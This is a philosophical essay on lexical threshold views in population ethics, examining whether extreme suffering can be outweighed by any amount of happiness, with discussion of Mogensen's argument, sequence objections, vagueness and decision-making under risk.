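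A more moderate view leaves only some populations unranked. Mogensen finds it plausible that some populations are neither better nor worse than others, nor exactly as good. He shows that if someone says this about a large number of tortured lives and a vast number of lives just below worth living, then, given his other assumptions, it would not be worse for all sentient life to vanish at once than to continue, provided the future would contain enough tortured lives. This holds however many other people there would be and however blissful their lives. The number of tortured lives might be ten billion, a minute fraction of 10²⁸. If the future would contain that many, the view implies that the ruler wouldn't make the world worse by using his weapon, though it doesn't imply that he should use it.

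## Is some suffering too bad for any happiness to outweigh?

On the lexical threshold view, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some severity, though enough happiness can outweigh milder suffering. This view keeps what is convincing about Harnad's title, which says that his orgasms cannot be traded off against other people's agony, but drops the claim that only pain matters. Fewer readers would have agreed with the title if it had said "mild headaches" instead of "agony". On the threshold view, Elif and Jonas's daughter would make the world better, because her eighty delightful years would outweigh one pinprick. Adding a child who faced decades of torture would make the world worse, no matter how many happy siblings were added with her.

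### What the view claims

Mogensen defines the view for whole lives. There is some terrible level of lifetime welfare, which we can call T, such that for any existing population X and any group Y of people with lives worth living,

$$X \succ X + Y + T$$

The symbol ≻ means "is better than". So adding nobody is better than adding one life at level T together with Y, even if Y contains a trillion people in bliss.

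The formula doesn't cover milder suffering, so even someone who thinks pleasure is worthless could accept it. To get a position between the classical sum and the pain-only view, we have to add that enough happiness can outweigh pain below the threshold.

The formula also applies to whole lifetimes. A woman who suffers an hour of torture and then has eighty wonderful years may have a life well worth living, in which case it would not be at level T. Other versions of the view apply the threshold to individual experiences. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, for example, gives extreme suffering of a certain intensity and duration priority over any amount of mild suffering.

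Mayerfeld compares one pain with another, whereas Mogensen's formula compares suffering with good lives. Knutsson finds both kinds of priority plausible, and it is hard to give extreme suffering absolute priority over happiness without also giving it absolute priority over milder pain. Enough happiness could outweigh a billion mild headaches, since they are below the threshold at which suffering can no longer be outweighed. If the headaches were at least as bad as a year of torture, the same happiness would outweigh the torture too. So anyone who says that no happiness can outweigh the torture has to say that no number of mild headaches could be as bad.

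### Adding up lists instead of numbers

Someone who adds up welfare can still accept thresholds, because we can add things that are not single numbers. Adding rules out thresholds only if a single ordinary number can represent each feeling, as Sidgwick assumed when he said that all our pleasures and pains bear finite ratios to each other. On that assumption, if torture counts as −1,000,000 and a pleasant afternoon as 1, then 1,000,001 pleasant afternoons outweigh the torture.

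Suppose we describe each person's welfare by a list with two entries. The first entry counts units of extreme suffering, as a negative number, and the second is all other pleasure minus all other pain. We add the lists entry by entry:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | (0, 5) | (0, 1,000,000) |
| Jack | (0, −3) | (−1, 1,000,000) |
| Total | (0, 2) | (−1, 2,000,000) |

We rank the totals by their first entries, and compare the second entries only if the first are equal. Philosophers call such rankings "lexical" because dictionaries order words this way. Outcome 1 is better, because 0 is higher than −1. The method treats Iris and Jack alike, adds up everyone's welfare and can rank any two totals, yet no amount of pleasure outweighs Jack's unit of extreme suffering.

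Infinite quantities can also represent suffering that no finite amount of happiness outweighs. In some number systems, an infinite quantity ω is smaller than ω + 1 and much smaller than 2ω. If torture counts as −ω, a million units of pleasure improve the total to −ω + 1,000,000, which is still far below zero. Ordinary infinity wouldn't work, because adding to it changes nothing, so two victims of torture would be no worse than one.

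So the classical utilitarian needs a further premise to show that happiness can outweigh any suffering. But the list has a consequence that may be as hard to accept as any consequence of the classical sum. In one future, somebody is tortured for seventy years, about 613,620 hours, and a trillion other people have happy lives. In another, the torture is one hour shorter, but the trillion others suffer just below the threshold for their whole lives. The list ranks the second future higher, because −613,619 is greater than −613,620.

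### Living through everyone's life

Defenders of a threshold sometimes use a version of C. I. Lewis's test, in which you imagine living all the lives in an outcome yourself. You know exactly how each experience would feel, make no mistakes in reasoning, and care only about your own pleasure and pain. Someone who would refuse seventy years of the worst possible torture followed by bliss, even if the bliss lasted until the end of the universe, seems to think that no amount of bliss could outweigh the torture. The refusal can't come from concern about the separateness of persons, because the same person gets the pain and the bliss.

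Some people say they would accept at once, and those who refuse may not be responding to the amount of bliss offered. If they feel equally certain about refusing ten billion years of bliss and 10¹⁰⁰ years, we can't tell whether no amount would be enough or whether some finite amount, too large to imagine, would be.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* questions this diagnosis with an analogy. Some philosophers think ugly art is bad in itself. They could still think extreme suffering is worse than any amount of ugly art, and we wouldn't naturally explain that view as trouble with large numbers. That is true, but ugly art and suffering are bad in quite different ways. Torture and headaches are both bad because of how they feel, so it is more natural to expect that enough headaches would be as bad as torture.

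The length of the torture also matters. Many people who would refuse seventy years of it might accept seventy minutes, or one second, for a long enough period of bliss. If only intensity mattered, they should refuse all three. A defender can make duration part of the threshold, as Mayerfeld does, but then has to explain how much torture is too much for any happiness to outweigh.

The test assumes that you know how everything would feel, but the people who take it are usually comfortable and guessing, as Omar was before his hour of pain. Someone having a cluster headache, one of the most painful conditions known, may say that no happiness could be worth that pain, which is good evidence of how bad the headache is but not of how good happiness can get.

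### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen reaches the threshold view without asking anyone what they would accept. He circulated his argument as a working paper in 2022, and Mogensen published it in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024. It uses three assumptions about the structure of "better than":

- **Completeness:** of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
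- **Separability:** adding the same people to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the ranking.

There are two further premises. The first denies Mulgan's Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. It holds that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living (call such a life L). The second is that adding enough lives that are not worth living, even if they are only just bad, makes things worse overall, however many excellent lives we add with them and however excellent those lives are.

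In the first stage of the proof, Mogensen shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad ones. Imagine that this is false. By completeness, one tortured life is then at least as good as some number of mildly bad lives, say 1,000. With ≽ for "is at least as good as", separability lets us add a tortured life to both sides, or 1,000 mildly bad lives to both sides, which gives

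$$2T \succeq T + 1{,}000L \succeq 2{,}000L$$

By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as 2,000 mildly bad ones. Repeating this step shows that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten trillion mildly bad ones. But we assumed that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones, so one tortured life must also be worse than any number of them.

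The second stage brings in the good lives. Take any population X and add as many blissful people, Y, as you like. By the premise about bad lives, there is some number n of mildly bad lives that would make the whole addition a change for the worse. By the first stage, a single tortured life is worse than those n lives, so putting it in their place makes things worse again:

$$X \succ X + Y + nL \succ X + Y + T$$

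By transitivity, X is better than X + Y + T, which is the threshold view. The argument works for any Y because n, the number of mildly bad lives, can be as large as we need, and one tortured life is worse than any number of them.

The argument combines a belief about severe and mild misery with a belief about mild misery and happiness, so it doesn't have to start with an intuition about torture and bliss. Many people who have never considered a threshold hold both beliefs.

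### What it costs to escape

Mogensen asks what we would have to give up to avoid the conclusion, without saying that we should accept it. Rachels and the philosopher Larry Temkin have questioned transitivity for other reasons, but Mogensen can't take its rejection seriously.

Giving up separability is more feasible, since some theories already reject it. For example, if we want the highest average welfare, whether a new child makes the world better depends on how well everyone else's life goes, including the ancient Egyptians'. Derek Parfit found this absurd, writing that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

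Mogensen finds it plausible that completeness fails, but rejecting it achieves little, because he needs it only in the first stage of his argument. Without it, the other premises still imply that some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is too many for any number of good lives to outweigh. He also shows in a footnote that if an addition to the population includes even one tortured life, it can't make things better or leave them equally good, however much bliss comes with it, though it may not make them worse.

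That leaves the two other premises. Someone who accepts the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion can reject the proof from the outset, but many people find that conclusion very hard to believe. Mogensen thinks his argument may be a reason to accept the conclusion and to judge the classical sum less harshly.

Or we could deny that enough bad lives always outweigh good ones, since some lives might be so good that they justify any number of mildly bad ones. We can again describe welfare by a two-entry list, but now the first entry records how a life goes in important respects, such as meaning and autonomy, and the second records how it goes in trivial ones. A great life might be (10, 5) and a mildly bad life (0, −1). One great life and a billion mildly bad ones come to (10, −999,999,995), which is still better than (0, 0) because its first entry is higher.

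In a summary of the paper, Southan notes that rejecting this premise may also let happy lives outweigh tortured ones. If a tortured life is (−8, −50), adding it to a great life gives (2, −45), which is better than (0, 0). So lists alone don't support a threshold for suffering. In Iris and Jack's table, happiness couldn't outweigh extreme suffering because nothing good counted in the first entry.

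Mogensen thinks the premise about bad lives could affect whether we judge the actual world to be good or bad overall. There are perhaps 10,000 trillion ants, and a cod may produce a million offspring, almost all of which die young. Many of these animals may have lives that are slightly bad on balance. If enough slightly bad lives outweigh any good ones, suffering may easily outweigh happiness overall. If not, the best human lives might be enough to make the world good.

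Mogensen suggests that even the lives of chickens raised for meat, if they are bad, are probably not far below zero. But if Sara Shields's very low score for those lives is right, they are not "only just" bad, and we can't avoid the problem this way in their case.

### Would the conclusion be so bad?

Mogensen thinks the biggest problem with the threshold view is that it seems to favour extinction, since a long future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. He suggests we could soften this by setting the threshold at a level of misery so extreme that we can't be confident anyone will ever reach it. He adds that the view only ranks populations, so we might have other strong reasons to keep humanity going.

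Vinding goes further in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*. The formula compares tortured lives only with good lives, so the other evils he sees in destroying the world can still count against extinction. Vinding also thinks humanity might abolish suffering, in which case its survival could be better even in the view of someone who cared only about the worst-off. He doubts that extinction would be bad if it happened because everyone chose not to have children.

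Supporters of the view sometimes appeal to stories like Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a joyful city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar. Some citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with them because they refuse to take part in a wrong, not because they have compared the child's suffering with the city's joy, since walking away doesn't help the child. He changes the story so that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy that happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the city's joy is too little to justify leaving her there.

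Vinding replies that the child's misery, though horrific, is far from the worst suffering there can be, and that the word "destroy" implies harms besides lost happiness. He is right that a supporter can set the threshold above the child's misery. But the higher the threshold, the less our reactions to cases we can imagine can help us.

### One per cent milder, ten times as many people

The most common objection to thresholds proceeds in small steps. Imagine that one person suffers a year of torture at intensity 100. Now imagine that ten people each suffer for a year at intensity 99. Surely that is worse, since the pain is almost as bad and there is ten times as much of it. It would be worse still if a hundred people suffered at one per cent below that. If we go on making the pain one per cent milder and the number of people ten times larger, we get this:

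| Step | Intensity | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 99 | 10 |
| 2 | 98.01 | 100 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 36.6 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 459 | 0.99 | 10⁴⁵⁹ |

If each step makes things worse, then by transitivity the last row is worse than the first. That would mean a year of barely noticeable pain for a vast number of people is worse than a year of torture for one person. Enough happiness can outweigh the barely noticeable pain, so it could outweigh the torture too, and there would be no threshold past which suffering is too bad for any happiness to outweigh.

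The critic doesn't need the number ten, only the claim that for each pain in the series, enough people with the slightly milder pain would be worse. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, explains that if some amount of torture is worse than any amount of mild headaches, and "at least as bad as" is complete and transitive, then some amount of one pain in the series must be worse than any amount of the next, slightly milder one. For example, some number of people in pain at intensity 60 might be worse than any number at 59.4. It is hard to believe that such a small difference could matter so much.

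### Where the chain might break

A defender can deny one of the steps. In *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, Vinding (2020) says critics often make this look silly by describing the cause of the pain instead of the pain itself. They ask, for instance, whether everything changes when a hot object becomes one degree hotter. But a threshold can depend on how bad the experience feels, and one more degree might turn a bearable pain into an unbearable one.

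This reply works against critics who measure pain by temperature. But the table lists how intense each pain feels, and each is only one per cent less intense than the last. To reject a step in the table, the defender must say either that felt intensity jumps, so that nobody can have a pain just below the unbearable, or that two pains can feel almost the same and still differ without limit in how bad they are.

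Some defenders try to make the break less sudden by letting the happiness needed to outweigh a pain grow without limit as the pain approaches the threshold. With a threshold at 80, for example, a pain of intensity s might require

$$H(s) = \frac{s}{80 - s}$$

units of happiness. That is 1 unit for a pain of 40, 79 units for a pain of 79 and 7,999 units for a pain of 79.99. Nothing outweighs a pain of 80. The curve makes the threshold look less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that there is one. If the happiness needed were s², it would also grow without limit as pain got worse, but every pain would have a finite price.

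Another reply is that several severe pains together can be worse than any number of mild ones, even if one severe pain is not. Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, uses a formal result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz to separate this claim from the stronger claim that a single instance of torture is worse than any number of stubbed toes. On the weaker claim, some number of instances of torture, say three, is worse than any number of stubbed toes, although one instance is not. In a series that runs from one stubbed toe to one, two and then three instances of torture, enough of each item would then be worse than one of the next, yet no number of stubbed toes would be as bad as three instances of torture.

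But the first stage of Mogensen's argument derives the stronger claim from the weaker one. If one instance of torture is no worse than a million stubbed toes, then by separability and transitivity three instances are no worse than three million stubbed toes. Anyone who relies on the weaker claim must therefore reject completeness or separability. Vinding mentions that one could reject separability by letting each extra mild pain add less badness than the one before. A year of mild headaches for you would then be less bad the more strangers already had headaches.

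The reply is more convincing when the pains occur in one mind. In another of Vinding's examples, a person can endure any one of three torture methods, but all three at once produce unbearable suffering. An intense headache and despair might interact similarly. Since each pain changes what the others are like, we have no reason to expect their badness to add up. This explains how several bearable pains could cross a threshold together, but it doesn't resolve the case of a series of single pains, each slightly milder than the last and each in a different person.

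Perhaps the threshold is vague. In a line of 1,000 people, each a millimetre shorter than the one before, the first might be 2.5 metres tall and the last about 1.5 metres. It seems that a millimetre can't make the difference between tall and not tall, but if we apply this principle all the way down the line, we have to call the last person tall. We conclude that "tall" is vague, not that everyone is tall. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that some step-by-step arguments about better and worse go wrong in the same way.

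On one theory of vagueness, there are many acceptable ways to make a vague word precise, and a statement is true if it holds on all of them. If the threshold could fall at any of 100 of the 459 steps, each step would hold on at least 99 of the 100 acceptable ways to draw the line. Each step would look right, and we could safely rely on a few in a row. But wherever we draw the line, one step fails, so we can't rely on all 459.

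Parfit and Rachels objected that the two kinds of argument differ, because a millimetre is supposed to make no difference to whether someone is tall, whereas each step in the series is supposed to make things worse. Thomas answers that we can restate the series. Applied to pain, his idea is to call an intensity "weighty" if enough people suffering at that intensity would be worse than the torture. Intensity 99 seems weighty, and a one per cent reduction doesn't seem able to change whether an intensity is weighty, yet on the threshold view a barely noticeable pain isn't weighty. This argument has the same form as the one about height.

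Thomas doesn't claim that vagueness is the best explanation of every such argument. Vagueness explains how there could be a threshold that we can't locate, but it is no reason to believe that there is one.

Knutsson considers a related reply in which claims can be true to a degree, not just true or false. It might be true to degree 0.7 that torture is worse than any number of mild headaches, although no such claim about two neighbours in the series is true to that degree. Whether the critic's argument remains valid depends on how we extend transitivity to degrees of truth. Knutsson finds that the argument is valid on several strong versions of transitivity but not on weaker ones, and he tentatively thinks most of the strong versions are implausible.

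Even when the argument fails, some of the implausibility can remain. In one of Knutsson's three-item series, the claim about the first and last items is true to degree 0.99, so the claims about neighbours must be true to at least degree 0.9. A longer series might make each claim about neighbours less implausible, but Knutsson leaves open by how much.

### Tiny chances of agony

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's ranking of gambles meets four conditions, we can give every outcome a single number so that a gamble they rank higher always has a higher expected value. This may seem to rule out thresholds, because with single numbers, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering.

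Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third is independence, which means that adding the same chance of the same outcome to two gambles doesn't change which is better. The fourth is continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain.

Omar met this condition when he found an 80 per cent chance of a concert and a 20 per cent chance of toothache as good as a quiet evening. But if we replace the toothache with decades of torture, a supporter of the threshold view will say that no chance of torture, however small, is worth taking for a concert. The view therefore violates continuity, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. This doesn't make the view incoherent. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if we drop continuity and keep the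 other conditions, lists of numbers can replace single numbers.

The theorem therefore can't refute the view unless we have an independent reason to accept continuity. Everyday risks provide one. The shop across the road sells better ice cream, but crossing the road adds a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident that would cause one unit of extreme suffering. If the better ice cream is worth 5 units of pleasure and the other is worth 1, the expected lists are

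$$(-0.000000001,\ 5) \quad \text{and} \quad (0,\ 1)$$

The second is better, so we shouldn't cross the road, even if the ice cream on the other side would give us a trillion units of pleasure. On this view, we should choose whichever option has the lowest expected amount of extreme suffering. That doesn't always mean doing nothing, because staying at home has risks too, such as a house fire. Two options almost never have exactly the same risk, so happiness would almost never affect our choice, even though it matters on this view.

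Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that theories of this kind may become absurdly demanding, or irrelevant to real decisions if, for instance, they apply only when the terrible outcome is certain. A compromise that ignores any risk below some level, such as one in a million, can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. If each act carries a risk of 0.6 in a million, either is permissible, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2 in a million, which is above the limit.

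Under the compromise, small risks can also add up to many victims. If a billion people each take a one-in-ten-million risk of torture, each risk is well below the limit, but we should expect about a hundred people to be tortured. Someone who believes that no amount of fun could justify even one case of torture can hardly accept that. For this reason, some supporters of a threshold accept that even the tiniest chance of extreme suffering takes priority.

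*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends theories with absolute priorities against this kind of criticism, arguing that they can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. For the threshold view, such guidance would have to allow us to cross the road for an ice cream but not to impose the same risk on a billion people for the same reward.

Critics can also use probability to make a new version of the step-by-step objection. Suppose the threshold is at 80, one person will suffer at intensity 79, and a million others will have good lives. We now add one percentage point to the chance that the person suffers at 80 instead, and double everyone else's happiness. That seems to be an improvement. After a hundred such changes, the person is certain to suffer at 80, and the others' happiness has doubled a hundred times. If every change was an improvement, happiness has outweighed a pain at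 the threshold. A jump in feeling between 79 and 80 doesn't block this argument, because the chance of the worse pain still rises gradually.

Mogensen sets the problem of risk aside because it affects one of his own premises, that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad lives. This premise already gives severe suffering absolute priority over mild suffering. Anyone who rejects all such priorities because of risk must therefore also reject this premise, which the proof needs.

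A person can avoid these difficulties and still refuse almost every trade of torture for pleasure by setting a finite but enormous exchange rate. Suppose it takes a trillion hours of bliss to outweigh one hour of torture. A one-in-a-billion chance of an hour's torture is then as bad as losing 1,000 hours of bliss, which is too much to risk for an ice cream. But a chance of one in ten thousand trillion is only as bad as losing about a third of a second of bliss, so crossing the road to get the ice cream can still be worthwhile.
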